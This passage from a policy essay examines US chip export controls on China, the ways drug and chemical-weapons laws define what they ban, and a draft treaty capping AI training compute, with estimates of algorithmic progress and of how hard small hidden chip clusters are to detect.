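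China's AI companies have responded in four main ways. The table gives a recent measure of each, mostly from *Geopolitics of AI* and *Diversion and resale* (2026), both by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. Epoch counts chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

| Response | Recent estimate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | Huawei makes less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 | Other Chinese chip companies |
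| Renting computers abroad | About 9 million H100-equivalents for rent, from chips sold in 2022–2025 | How much of this Chinese companies use |
| Illegal imports | 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 | Anything since then |
| More efficient models | The best Chinese models are several months behind the best American ones | How far behind they would be without the controls |

Chinese-made chips had taken over the Chinese market by August 2026, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. They faced little foreign competition, which makes this less impressive. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis expected SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's processors, to raise its advanced capacity from 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. But extra processors are of little use without fast memory, which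 China struggles to make. Epoch thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

The figure for rented computers comes from *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* and covers everything that customers anywhere could rent, so it is only an upper limit for China. American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips in other countries even if they couldn't buy them, until a new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. The rule can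 also cover chips already installed, and it requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It came four years after the first controls, and it is too early to know how well it works.

Illegal chip imports are hard to count. Epoch estimated about 530,000 H100-equivalents from chips that had allegedly gone missing from lawful trade, and about 700,000 from sales inside China. Its combined estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power, but the 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of the trade the authorities and journalists have discovered. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, also with a very wide range.

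Chinese developers have also learned to do more with the chips they have. The best-known example is DeepSeek, which reported at the end of 2024 that it had trained a competitive model with far less computing than Western companies had used for similar ones. The shortage of chips presumably encouraged this work. But DeepSeek published its methods, so an American company with many more chips could use them too.

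### Two governments restrict the same chip

The Nvidia H200 is an older chip but still very useful. In December 2025, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters still ran mainly on chips from the same generation, Hopper, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

That month President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, and from January 2026 officials judged each application separately. The conditions included a 25% tariff and capped shipments to China at half the number that went to American customers (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). But in July a senior American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

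By then Beijing was holding up the trade, because it wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. It let in some chips from August. But according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, while several large Internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. An H200 counts as roughly one H100-equivalent, so the chips in Hong Kong had nearly as much computing power as all illegal imports up to the end of 2025, by Epoch's central estimate.

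On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China, although it had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

### Did the controls buy time or build a rival?

To measure the effect of the controls, we would need to know what China would have done without them. Furman and colleagues could compare stem cells with another field of biology, but no country similar enough to China was free to buy the chips. Comparing the years before and after 2022 doesn't help much either, because ChatGPT came out the month after the controls began and set off a worldwide rush for chips. The United States had also been restricting Huawei since 2019, and the Chinese government was already subsidising its chip industry.

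Supporters of the controls can point to China's small share of AI computing power. Epoch estimates that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Prices also suggest that the controls hurt. According to CNA, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China by the end of October 2026, three times as much as a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Buyers wouldn't pay that if they had a good alternative. But demand was also rising quickly, and Beijing's own restrictions made H200s scarcer, so the US controls can't account for the whole increase.

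The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller than the gap in chips. This may be partly because even a severe chip shortage causes only a short delay when algorithms and chip supply improve quickly. If, to use invented growth rates, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third every year while China's supply of chips tripled, China's effective computing power would grow ninefold a year. Starting with a seventh of the leader's computing power would then put it only about eleven months behind (log 7 / log 9). Chinese companies can also learn from published research and rent chips abroad, and American companies use many of their own chips to serve customers instead of training new models.

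Critics of the controls worry more about the long run. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that keeping American companies out of China could help their Chinese competitors. Huawei now has customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and it can use the revenue to develop better chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, made a related argument in January, saying that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen American technology.

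China might well have built a chip industry without the export controls, as it built solar panel and electric car industries when no foreign government was refusing to supply it. The controls probably sped this up by making Chinese AI companies willing to buy worse chips from Huawei. Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that it now wants independence from American suppliers even if it has to give up a lot. If so, lifting the controls wouldn't restore those suppliers' old market in China.

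Both readings could be right, since a control can delay a rival for several years and leave it stronger afterwards. So far the evidence for the delay is better. Huawei is growing, but Nvidia is growing faster, and that will probably continue as long as China can't make or buy enough memory. The satellite rules caused no such delay because European companies already had everything they needed.

### A moratorium in one country

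In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, called in an open letter for AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if they didn't stop quickly.

Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argued that an American moratorium "would have no force internationally", so companies and governments elsewhere would carry on while the United States lost expertise, jobs and its lead. It also argued that a moratorium would be hard to enforce even at home, because data and computing power are "readily accessible", unlike the materials for a nuclear weapon.

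Encryption is a good precedent for this objection, but the chip controls are a poor one. China, a rich country with excellent engineers, has spent four years trying to get enough computing power. If most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, an American moratorium would immediately stop much of the world's most advanced training. Foreign companies also have less money to take over the work. Epoch reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

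That advantage could disappear quickly if the moratorium covered only training. American companies would need fewer chips, Nvidia would look for other buyers, and researchers would look for jobs. Selling other countries the chips that American laboratories would have used would help the work move abroad, so a moratorium would also need export controls.

Supporters of a pause reply that the leading country can bring others in. The open letter asked for a pause that would "include all key actors" and that outsiders could verify. If other governments are racing mainly because they fear an American lead, they have less reason to race once the United States stops. The United States could also require its trading partners to adopt the same restraint. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule of November 2026 already applies to data centres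 worldwide that contain American chips. In principle, a government that can require a licence to rent out those chips could also limit what people train with them.

China would be the hardest country to persuade in this way. It has left 600,000 American chips waiting in Hong Kong, so offering more or threatening to withhold them may not sway it much. The United States will also lose influence over other countries if Huawei eventually has good chips to sell them, so it would have a better chance of bringing them in while its suppliers are still this far ahead.

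## Can a law cover routes that nobody has found yet?

Even a ban that every government signed would forbid only what its wording covered, and people with money at stake would look for what it left out. The four main ways to define what a law forbids are to name particular items, a family of items with a similar structure, an effect, or a purpose.

| What the law names | What a maker must change to stay legal | Lawful work it catches | Example |
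|---|---|---|---|
| Particular items | Any detail that makes the product a different item | Only work with the listed items | Most drug laws |
| A family | The basic structure | Work with harmless or useful members of the family | China's ban on nitazenes (2025) |
| An effect | The effect, which is usually what customers want | Anything else with that effect, unless the law exempts it | Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act (2016) |
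| A purpose | The purpose, or the evidence of it | Very little, if people can justify what they hold | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) |

### One drug at a time

When a law bans drugs by listing them, a chemist can look up whether a substance is illegal, and a prosecutor only has to show that a seized powder contains a listed drug. But a maker who alters a small part of the molecule may get a drug that has much the same effect and isn't on the list. Officials call drugs that appear in this way new psychoactive substances.

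By June 2026 the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) was monitoring 1,050 new psychoactive substances, according to Agence Europe's *EU Drugs Agency worried about spread of new synthetic molecules* (2026). Fifty of these were first detected in Europe in 2025, nearly one a week. EUDA's *Understanding Europe’s drug situation in 2026* (2026) describes a "reactive replacement strategy", in which producers switch to new drugs and ingredients to get round the law. For example, after HHC, a modified form of a natural cannabis compound, came under international control, other semi-synthetic cannabinoids became widely available.

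Some replacements for HHC appeared before it came under international control in 2025. Of the 20 new cannabinoids that European countries identified in 2024, 18 were semi-synthetic, according to EUDA's *New psychoactive substances* (2025). Their makers may have been reacting to earlier national bans.

Producers do the same with ingredients, using "designer precursors" that aren't on the list but resemble a controlled precursor closely enough to replace it. EUDA says these chemicals usually have no known legitimate use, so a broader definition could probably ban them with little disruption to anyone else.

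A count of new drugs doesn't measure how many people take them, because a powder that police found once counts as much as one that thousands use every weekend. EUDA also thinks that controls in Europe and the source countries have helped reduce the number of new drugs that appear each year, especially in families that governments targeted, such as fentanyls.

How well a list of banned drugs works depends on how quickly officials ban each drug and how quickly makers replace it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials need twelve months to notice and ban a drug, and makers then need three months to replace it. A legal version is on sale for 12 of every 15 months, or 80% of the time. If officials ban each drug within three months instead, that falls to 50%. A broader definition can have the same effect if it lengthens the makers' delay to twelve months while officials still take twelve.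 Neither change helps much if makers have the next drug ready before the ban.

### Whole families

The United States passed the Analogue Act in 1986 to try to control close imitations of banned drugs, called analogues, before makers developed them. The Act covers a substance if its structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug on one of the two strictest American lists. Most courts also require that the substance have a similar or stronger effect, or that the seller claim it does. The government can then treat the substance as a banned drug if the seller intends people to consume it.

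The Act therefore combines tests of chemical family, effect and purpose, which gives defendants several things to dispute. Chemists have no agreed measure of how similar two molecules are. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado dismissed charges over one drug because even government chemists disagreed about whether it was similar enough, so the defendants could hardly have known it was illegal. Sellers also printed "not for human consumption" on packets of drugs they called bath salts. One of them took his case to the Supreme Court, which ruled in 2015 that prosecutors must prove a seller knew either that the drug was illegal or the features that made it an analogue.

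A precise family definition avoids much of this trouble. It describes a basic structure and specifies which parts may vary, so a chemist can work out whether a drug that nobody has made yet would be illegal.

China came to this approach gradually. In 2017 it announced controls on four named drugs (DEA, *China Announces Scheduling Controls Of New Psychoactive Substances/fentanyl-class Substances*, 2017). It controlled fentanyl-like drugs as a class in 2019, but in July 2024 it went back to naming substances and added 46 to its list. *China to regulate all nitazene-related substances* (Wang, 2025) reported that within a year, officials had found people abusing new substitutes for those substances.

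China therefore put all nitazenes, another group of very strong opioids, under control as a family on 1 July 2025. Britain had adopted a similar definition covering the whole family in January, according to UNODC's *China* (2025), a notice from the United Nations drugs office. The office had by then recorded 30 nitazenes. International law still controls them individually. It added four in 2025 and, according to UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026), two more in 2026.

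When China's ban took effect, the drug-policy site TalkingDrugs predicted in *Will China's Nitazenes Ban Work?* that another family of opioids might replace both fentanyls and nitazenes. By June 2026 European countries were reporting more orphines, a different family of strong opioids, and EUDA thought the increase was "likely linked" to the Chinese ban. EUDA based this on the timing, and it is too early to say whether orphines will become as common as nitazenes. Over a third of EU countries have found an orphine in the past five years, compared with three quarters that have found a nitazene.

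Makers can also avoid a family ban by selling the ingredients instead of the finished drug, as Chinese suppliers began doing with fentanyl after 2019. China controlled two more of those ingredients in July 2025. A family ban seems to work quite well against small changes to a drug, but it doesn't cover a different molecule with the same effect or the ingredients of the banned drug.

### Anything that affects the mind

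A law that bans drugs by their effect is much harder for makers to get around, because customers are paying for the effect. Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 bans the production, supply, import and export of any substance that can affect someone's "mental functioning or emotional state" by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Read literally, that definition would include coffee, so Parliament exempted caffeine, alcohol, tobacco, food and medicines, along with activities such as health care and research. Possessing one of the banned drugs for personal use is an offence only in prisons and other places of custody.

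One of the Act's aims was to end the "cat and mouse" between legislators and makers. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that shops had largely stopped selling the drugs openly. Within six months, police had identified 332 shops that no longer sold them and another 31 that had closed. Most British online sellers had withdrawn before the Act came into force.

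Use fell considerably among adults, mainly those aged 16 to 24. The Home Office thought the Act was probably a large part of the reason, since overall drug use hadn't fallen. The Act had less effect on the shops, because the authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland had ended nearly all of that trade before it came into force. Those in Northern Ireland had used ordinary consumer protection rules.

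Other results were much worse. Use remained high among homeless people and in prisons, and rose in some prisons. It didn't fall significantly among children. Street dealers replaced the shops as the main source, especially for synthetic cannabinoids. Interviews suggested that some vulnerable users had moved to older drugs such as heroin. Deaths linked to the new drugs fell in England and Wales but rose significantly in Scotland.

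New drugs also kept appearing, even though changing the molecule no longer avoided the British ban. The Home Office offered two possible reasons. Penalties are heavier under the older Misuse of Drugs Act, which covers only the drugs it specifies, so a dealer selling a new drug still risked a shorter sentence than one selling a drug covered by that Act. Makers also sell worldwide and may have been designing drugs to get round other countries' laws.

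In *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), the campaign group Transform called the review an admission of "extensive failure", while the Home Office concluded that most of the main aims appeared to have been achieved. The Act did fairly well at reducing the number of users but badly at stopping the invention of new drugs, though a single country probably can't stop that however it words its law.

Proving an effect in court also took a lot of work. A laboratory first has to match the seized substance to a reference sample. If government scientists have already tested that substance, they provide statements and an expert witness. If it is new, the police have to commission tests. Although the Act names no drugs, prosecutors still have to prove the effect of each one separately. In Scotland, where evidence needs corroboration, the necessary documents weren't ready until May 2017, a year after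 the Act came into force.

Defendants argued that laughing gas was an exempt medicine, that it wasn't psychoactive, and that the official tests couldn't show synthetic cannabinoids were psychoactive. The courts rejected all three arguments, but the Court of Appeal didn't settle whether laughing gas was psychoactive until 2018. Prosecutors in England and Wales brought 215 cases under the Act in 2017, compared with about 42,000 under the Misuse of Drugs Act. The Act has no general possession offence, which must explain part of the difference.

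The government continued to add drugs to the older law, including a new generation of synthetic cannabinoids in December 2016 and 29 other drugs the following June. Britain therefore controls drugs in two stages. The broad Act makes it illegal to sell a drug from the day somebody invents it, and officials can impose heavier penalties under the older law once they know how harmful the drug is.

### Anything meant as a weapon

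The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and bans chemicals according to their intended use. It counts every toxic chemical, and every precursor of one, as a chemical weapon unless somebody makes or keeps it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research, medicine, law enforcement or protection against chemical weapons. This rule is called the general purpose criterion. It applies whether or not the treaty lists the chemical, according to *What is a Chemical Weapon?* from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty.

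A maker can't get round this rule by altering a molecule, and the rule leaves nearly all of the chemical industry alone. Armies used chlorine as a weapon in the First World War, but a waterworks can lawfully keep it to disinfect drinking water. Since nobody can observe an owner's purpose directly, the treaty also requires that the type and quantity of a chemical fit the reason its owner gives. A waterworks can easily explain a few weeks' supply of chlorine, but an artillery base couldn't easily explain a hundred tonnes of it.

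The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. They determine what governments must report and what inspectors routinely check, but not which chemicals are illegal as weapons.

That distinction mattered in March 2018, when somebody tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, with a Novichok in Salisbury, England. Novichoks are nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed in secret during the Cold War. A woman who came across a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison died that summer. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement.

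At the time, the treaty's schedules didn't include any Novichoks. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but kept them out of the negotiations, because naming them could have exposed intelligence sources and told other countries about a new kind of weapon. The general purpose criterion still made it illegal to use one to kill somebody. A list of dangerous things can also help people who want to make them, and broad wording lets legislators ban something without publishing what it is.

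In November 2019, members agreed to list Novichoks, and the change took effect in June 2020. Governments must now declare facilities that work with the listed agents, report each year what they have made and plan to make, give notice of transfers to other countries, and let inspectors in, according to OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). Small research laboratories are exempt.

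Before the listing, a government that kept a Novichok could say it was studying protection against attacks, and somebody would have had to show that it was lying. Now a government that fails to declare work it should have declared has broken the rules, whatever its purpose. Inspectors can establish a missing declaration much more easily than an intention.

The listing still came 20 months after the attack, partly because Russia objected to the first proposal and put forward its own. Governments also didn't have to declare facilities they had already dismantled. A month after Britain's accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre where, according to former Soviet weapons scientists, Novichoks were first developed. The schedules also have gaps, and Costanzi and Koblentz wanted members to list more related agents. These gaps do less damage than gaps in a list of drugs,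 because an unlisted agent is still illegal as a weapon and only escapes some of the reporting and inspection.

Inspections also cover some plants that make chemicals the treaty doesn't list, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, a page from India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory, and the other member may not refuse, as OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* explains. None of this prevented the attack in Salisbury, which was illegal under the treaty.

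### What broad wording costs

Broad wording gives people less warning of what the law forbids. In Pennsylvania, a woman spread irritating chemicals on the car, letterbox and door handle of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged her under the American law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, since the chemicals were toxic and she had meant to hurt someone. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress hadn't intended the law to cover such a local crime. Courts can narrow a broad law in this way, but by then someone has been prosecuted.

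Banning a whole family of drugs can also restrict useful research. When Britain controlled the new generation of synthetic cannabinoids as a group, it had to exempt several compounds with legitimate medical uses. Legislators can exempt medicines they know about, but the ban will still cover any in the same family that nobody has discovered yet.

The Home Office knew of no harm to research or other exempt activities from the Psychoactive Substances Act. This is some evidence that broad wording needn't deter scientists, although Parliament had exempted research by name and was mainly concerned with people who sold drugs to the public. A law against developing a technology can't exempt research so easily, because it is meant to stop research into that technology. Scientists who can't tell exactly what such a law forbids may also avoid research that it allows, as some American stem cell researchers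 may have done in 2001.

Broad bans are also harder to verify. An inspector can test for a listed chemical, but would need experiments to show an effect, or evidence of people's plans to show a purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this better than most laws because it uses its broad rule to decide what is illegal and its lists of chemicals (the schedules) to direct inspectors. Inspectors may still be slow to notice a new method, as Barnard and colleagues warned in 1946, although the law can punish the people who used it if somebody finds out.

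Punishment afterwards may be enough for a new drug, since a court can stop the seller before most of the harm is done. It doesn't work for a technology that might do all its damage the first time. For AI, a limit on training compute resembles a list. A company can tell in advance whether a planned training run is legal, and it can stay within the limit by finding a better algorithm. A ban on superintelligence is defined by an effect instead, so a company can't avoid it with a better algorithm. But regulators can't test what a system does until somebody has built it, and by then it may be too late. They would also need something to measure beforehand, and computing power is one of the few options.

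## If large AI training runs were banned, which routes would stay open?

Computing power is easier to measure than anything else that goes into AI, because it comes from chips, which inspectors can count. Researchers can change jobs without telling a regulator, and they can email an algorithm, but a large training run takes a building full of expensive equipment. An Nvidia H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ operations (FLOP) a second, and a laboratory might get 40% of that in practice. The laboratory would need about 29,000 of these chips to finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

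Few companies can make AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that Nvidia designs the vast majority of them and that TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. One company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the supply of fast memory. Anyone building a secret supply chain would have to reproduce what all these companies do.

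*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives another reason to act at the training stage. Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but anyone with a copy can run it on a few. Once a dangerous model exists, regulators would have to watch far smaller groups of chips.

### The limits in the draft treaty

Scher and Barnett work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as do Yudkowsky and Soares. The 2025 paper contains a draft treaty to carry out their proposed halt, which the United States and China would lead. The treaty's main limits on computing are as follows.

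| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve the run and may monitor it |
| Further training of a model that already exists | More than 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Keeping chips together outside monitored sites | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Forbidden |

These limits are low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the treaty's ceiling. Scher and colleagues set it low partly because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and partly to leave a margin for better algorithms.

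Companies could keep running existing models at the monitored sites. The treaty would keep the chips where inspectors can see them, and customers would use them over the Internet. This resembles the 1946 plan for uranium, except that private companies could still own the equipment. With pseudoephedrine, by contrast, American regulators let pharmacies sell the drug and tried to check who bought it.

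The 16-chip limit restricts how much training can happen out of inspectors' sight. At 40% use, 16 H100s do 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they need about five years to reach the forbidden level of 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 50% use and less precise arithmetic, which the chip does twice as fast. On either set of assumptions, somebody with 16 hidden chips could reach the monitored level within a few weeks, but a run of 10²⁶ operations would take centuries.

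A set of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few hobbyists. But it would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They aren't sure about 1,000, and they expect sets of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

### How quickly would better algorithms get under the limit?

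A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today exceeds the treaty's limit by a factor of 100. If algorithmic progress divides the compute needed for a given capability by *g* each year, developers could legally train an equally capable model after log 100 / log *g* years. Published estimates of *g* range from about 3 to 60, partly because they measure different things.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given score at predicting text halved about every eight months. This estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a large amount of text.

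Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale of capability, and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. As a check, it looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. Those reductions ranged from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but the paper calls this check quite unreliable because there were so few data.

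The highest estimates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper fitted a trend line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least compute. Its estimates include gains from post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or solve problems.

| Source | What falls each year | Rate | Time for 10²⁶ to fall to 10²⁴ |
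|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training compute for a given score at predicting text | 3x | 4.2 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for a given level on a combined scale | 6x | 2.6 years |
| MIRI, low estimate | Training compute needed to catch up with earlier models | 16x | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, high estimate | The same | 60x | 1.1 years |

Even the lowest rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, so the fall to 10²⁴ could take between 2.8 and 7.8 years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the progress may come from better training data, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misleading name.

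The MIRI rates describe catching up, which is usually easier than going first. A developer who is catching up knows that the goal is possible, can read about how others reached it, and may be able to learn from their models. One reader who replied to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on the forum LessWrong thought it overestimated even catch-up progress, and pointed out that it measured what it took to reach benchmark scores. Developers can train a model to do well on a popular test without making it equally good at other work.

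A ban on superintelligence is mainly concerned with models nobody has trained yet. If everyone obeyed the ceiling, no developer would be further ahead for others to catch up with. The rates of 16x and 60x are therefore more useful for estimating how soon a small company could reproduce one of today's leading models, which the treaty would let people use anyway, than how soon anyone could surpass those models with 10²⁴ FLOP. Rates nearer the lower estimates seem more plausible for surpassing them, though a single discovery could produce a much larger gain than the average. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years' progress at 3x a year.

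Better algorithms also make illegal training easier to hide. If the computation required falls from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ operations, a 100-day run needs 290 chips instead of 29,000, and inspectors would struggle to find a site that small. To keep the same limit on what people can train in secret, regulators would have to divide the 16-chip limit by three every year, and it would reach a single chip in about two and a half years. The draft treaty therefore restricts some AI research as well. Barnett thinks controls on computing would probably become infeasible if progress continued unabated, for example once somebody could train a dangerous model on one consumer graphics card.

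### Would algorithms keep improving without bigger computers?

All of those rates come from years when developers were also greatly increasing the compute they used. If some of the progress depended on that increase, a ban on large runs would slow progress.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to work out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 that Ho and colleagues measured. They took a small modern language model, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same score. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an older design called the LSTM, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient. Even after they added published estimates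 for inventions they hadn't tested, the total gain was about 76-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold to 29-fold within the experiments, and to about 350-fold when they extended the trend to 2023 computing budgets. The other large gain came from a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data, which also helps more in large runs. Including these two changes, they could account for a 3,360-fold improvement, and the two changes made up 88% of it when counted in doublings.

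They concluded that limits on computing, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. An idea that greatly improves a large run can look unremarkable in a small one, so researchers with small computers benefit less from such ideas and may overlook them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest article by researchers at the University of Chicago's XLab, similarly reports that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

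This is good evidence that the usual estimates overstate progress at a fixed scale, but the exact figures are uncertain. The transformers that Gundlach and colleagues trained had at most 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so their results for 2023 are extrapolated to runs many thousands of times larger. They also ran no experiments on training data, which may account for much of the progress.

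The treaty's ceiling would also leave researchers with a lot of computing power. A laboratory at the ceiling could use 77 times the 2023 budget in these calculations, which was 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. It would keep everything the transformer offers at that scale, but would lose the further gains that developers used to get by using the same algorithms in ever larger runs, and any inventions that work only above 10²⁴ FLOP.

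*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the difference with two formulas. Economists usually treat capability *C* as algorithm quality *A* multiplied by training compute *T*, so better algorithms always help. An extreme alternative is

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where min means the smaller of the two. If *A* and *T* are both 10, capability is 100 under either formula. Raising *A* to 40 takes it to 400 under the usual formula and leaves it at 100 under the other, because there isn't enough compute to make use of the better algorithm.

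The same paper accepts the evidence that past progress favoured large runs, but suggests that developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they were planning larger and larger ones. If large runs were banned, they might look for algorithms that work well with less compute. Methamphetamine producers improved their second-best method once ephedrine became scarce, and DeepSeek seems to have responded to the chip shortage in a similar way. Nobody has seen what a whole field of well-paid researchers would find under a permanent limit on run size, so past progress at small scale may underestimate it.

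### Can researchers replace computing power?

Whether more or better researchers could make up for missing chips depends on whether the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this number from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. If companies responded by using much more computing per employee, that suggests they could easily substitute one for the other.

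The first version of their model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which suggested that research compute and researchers were good substitutes. In the second version, researchers have to test their ideas in experiments close to the size of the largest current models. Research then depends on how many such experiments a company can afford, and each one becomes more expensive as the models grow. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in the model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

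The data can't show which version is right. They cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess how much compute went into research. Based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. In the second version, this implies that the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong if it did.

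A cap on the size of training runs might leave researchers with plenty of chips even if the second version is right. The 29,000 chips that could have trained one model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days could instead train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP every day. The largest legal experiment would also stay the same size, so a company could afford more of them each year as chips got cheaper. A law that only capped individual runs could give a laboratory more compute for finding better algorithms than it had before. The draft treaty partly avoids this by requiring approval for every run above 10²² FLOP, and inspectors would allow only techniques on an approved list.

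How easily research labour can substitute for chips matters more if AI systems can do the research themselves. A company might be able to run a million copies of a good AI researcher, far more than the number of good human researchers it could hire. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips is above 1, the extra labour could make up for a shortage of chips for experiments, although the copies need chips too. If it is well below 1, the copies would spend much of their time waiting for experimental results.

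### Leaders and followers

Better algorithms help everyone who learns about them, including companies that could never have afforded the original training run. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it. For example, training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better model, which helps the richest developers as well.

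As an invented example, suppose a leader can spend 100, a follower can spend 10, and a dangerous capability costs 300. The leader can reach that capability once efficiency has tripled. The follower has to wait for a thirtyfold increase, and by then the leader has moved on to something else. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments can deal with the most severe risks for a time by supervising a few large developers, which will probably encounter new dangers first, and can use the time before others catch up to prepare defences.

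A ceiling on training would change this pattern, because the leader could no longer use its extra money for a larger run. Everyone able to pay for 10²⁴ FLOP would compete at the same scale. A run of that size takes about 700,000 hours on an H100, which would cost $1.4 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. Many companies and universities could afford that if they had permission. If algorithms then improved enough to make a run of that size dangerous, governments might have to watch hundreds of possible developers instead of a handful.

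The leading companies would still have better researchers, and they could keep their discoveries secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) recognises that secrecy could considerably slow smaller developers, but argues that they would eventually catch up if some progress spreads through the whole field. A ban would give the leading companies another reason to hide discoveries that made training cheaper, because publishing them might prompt regulators to lower the size limit on training runs.

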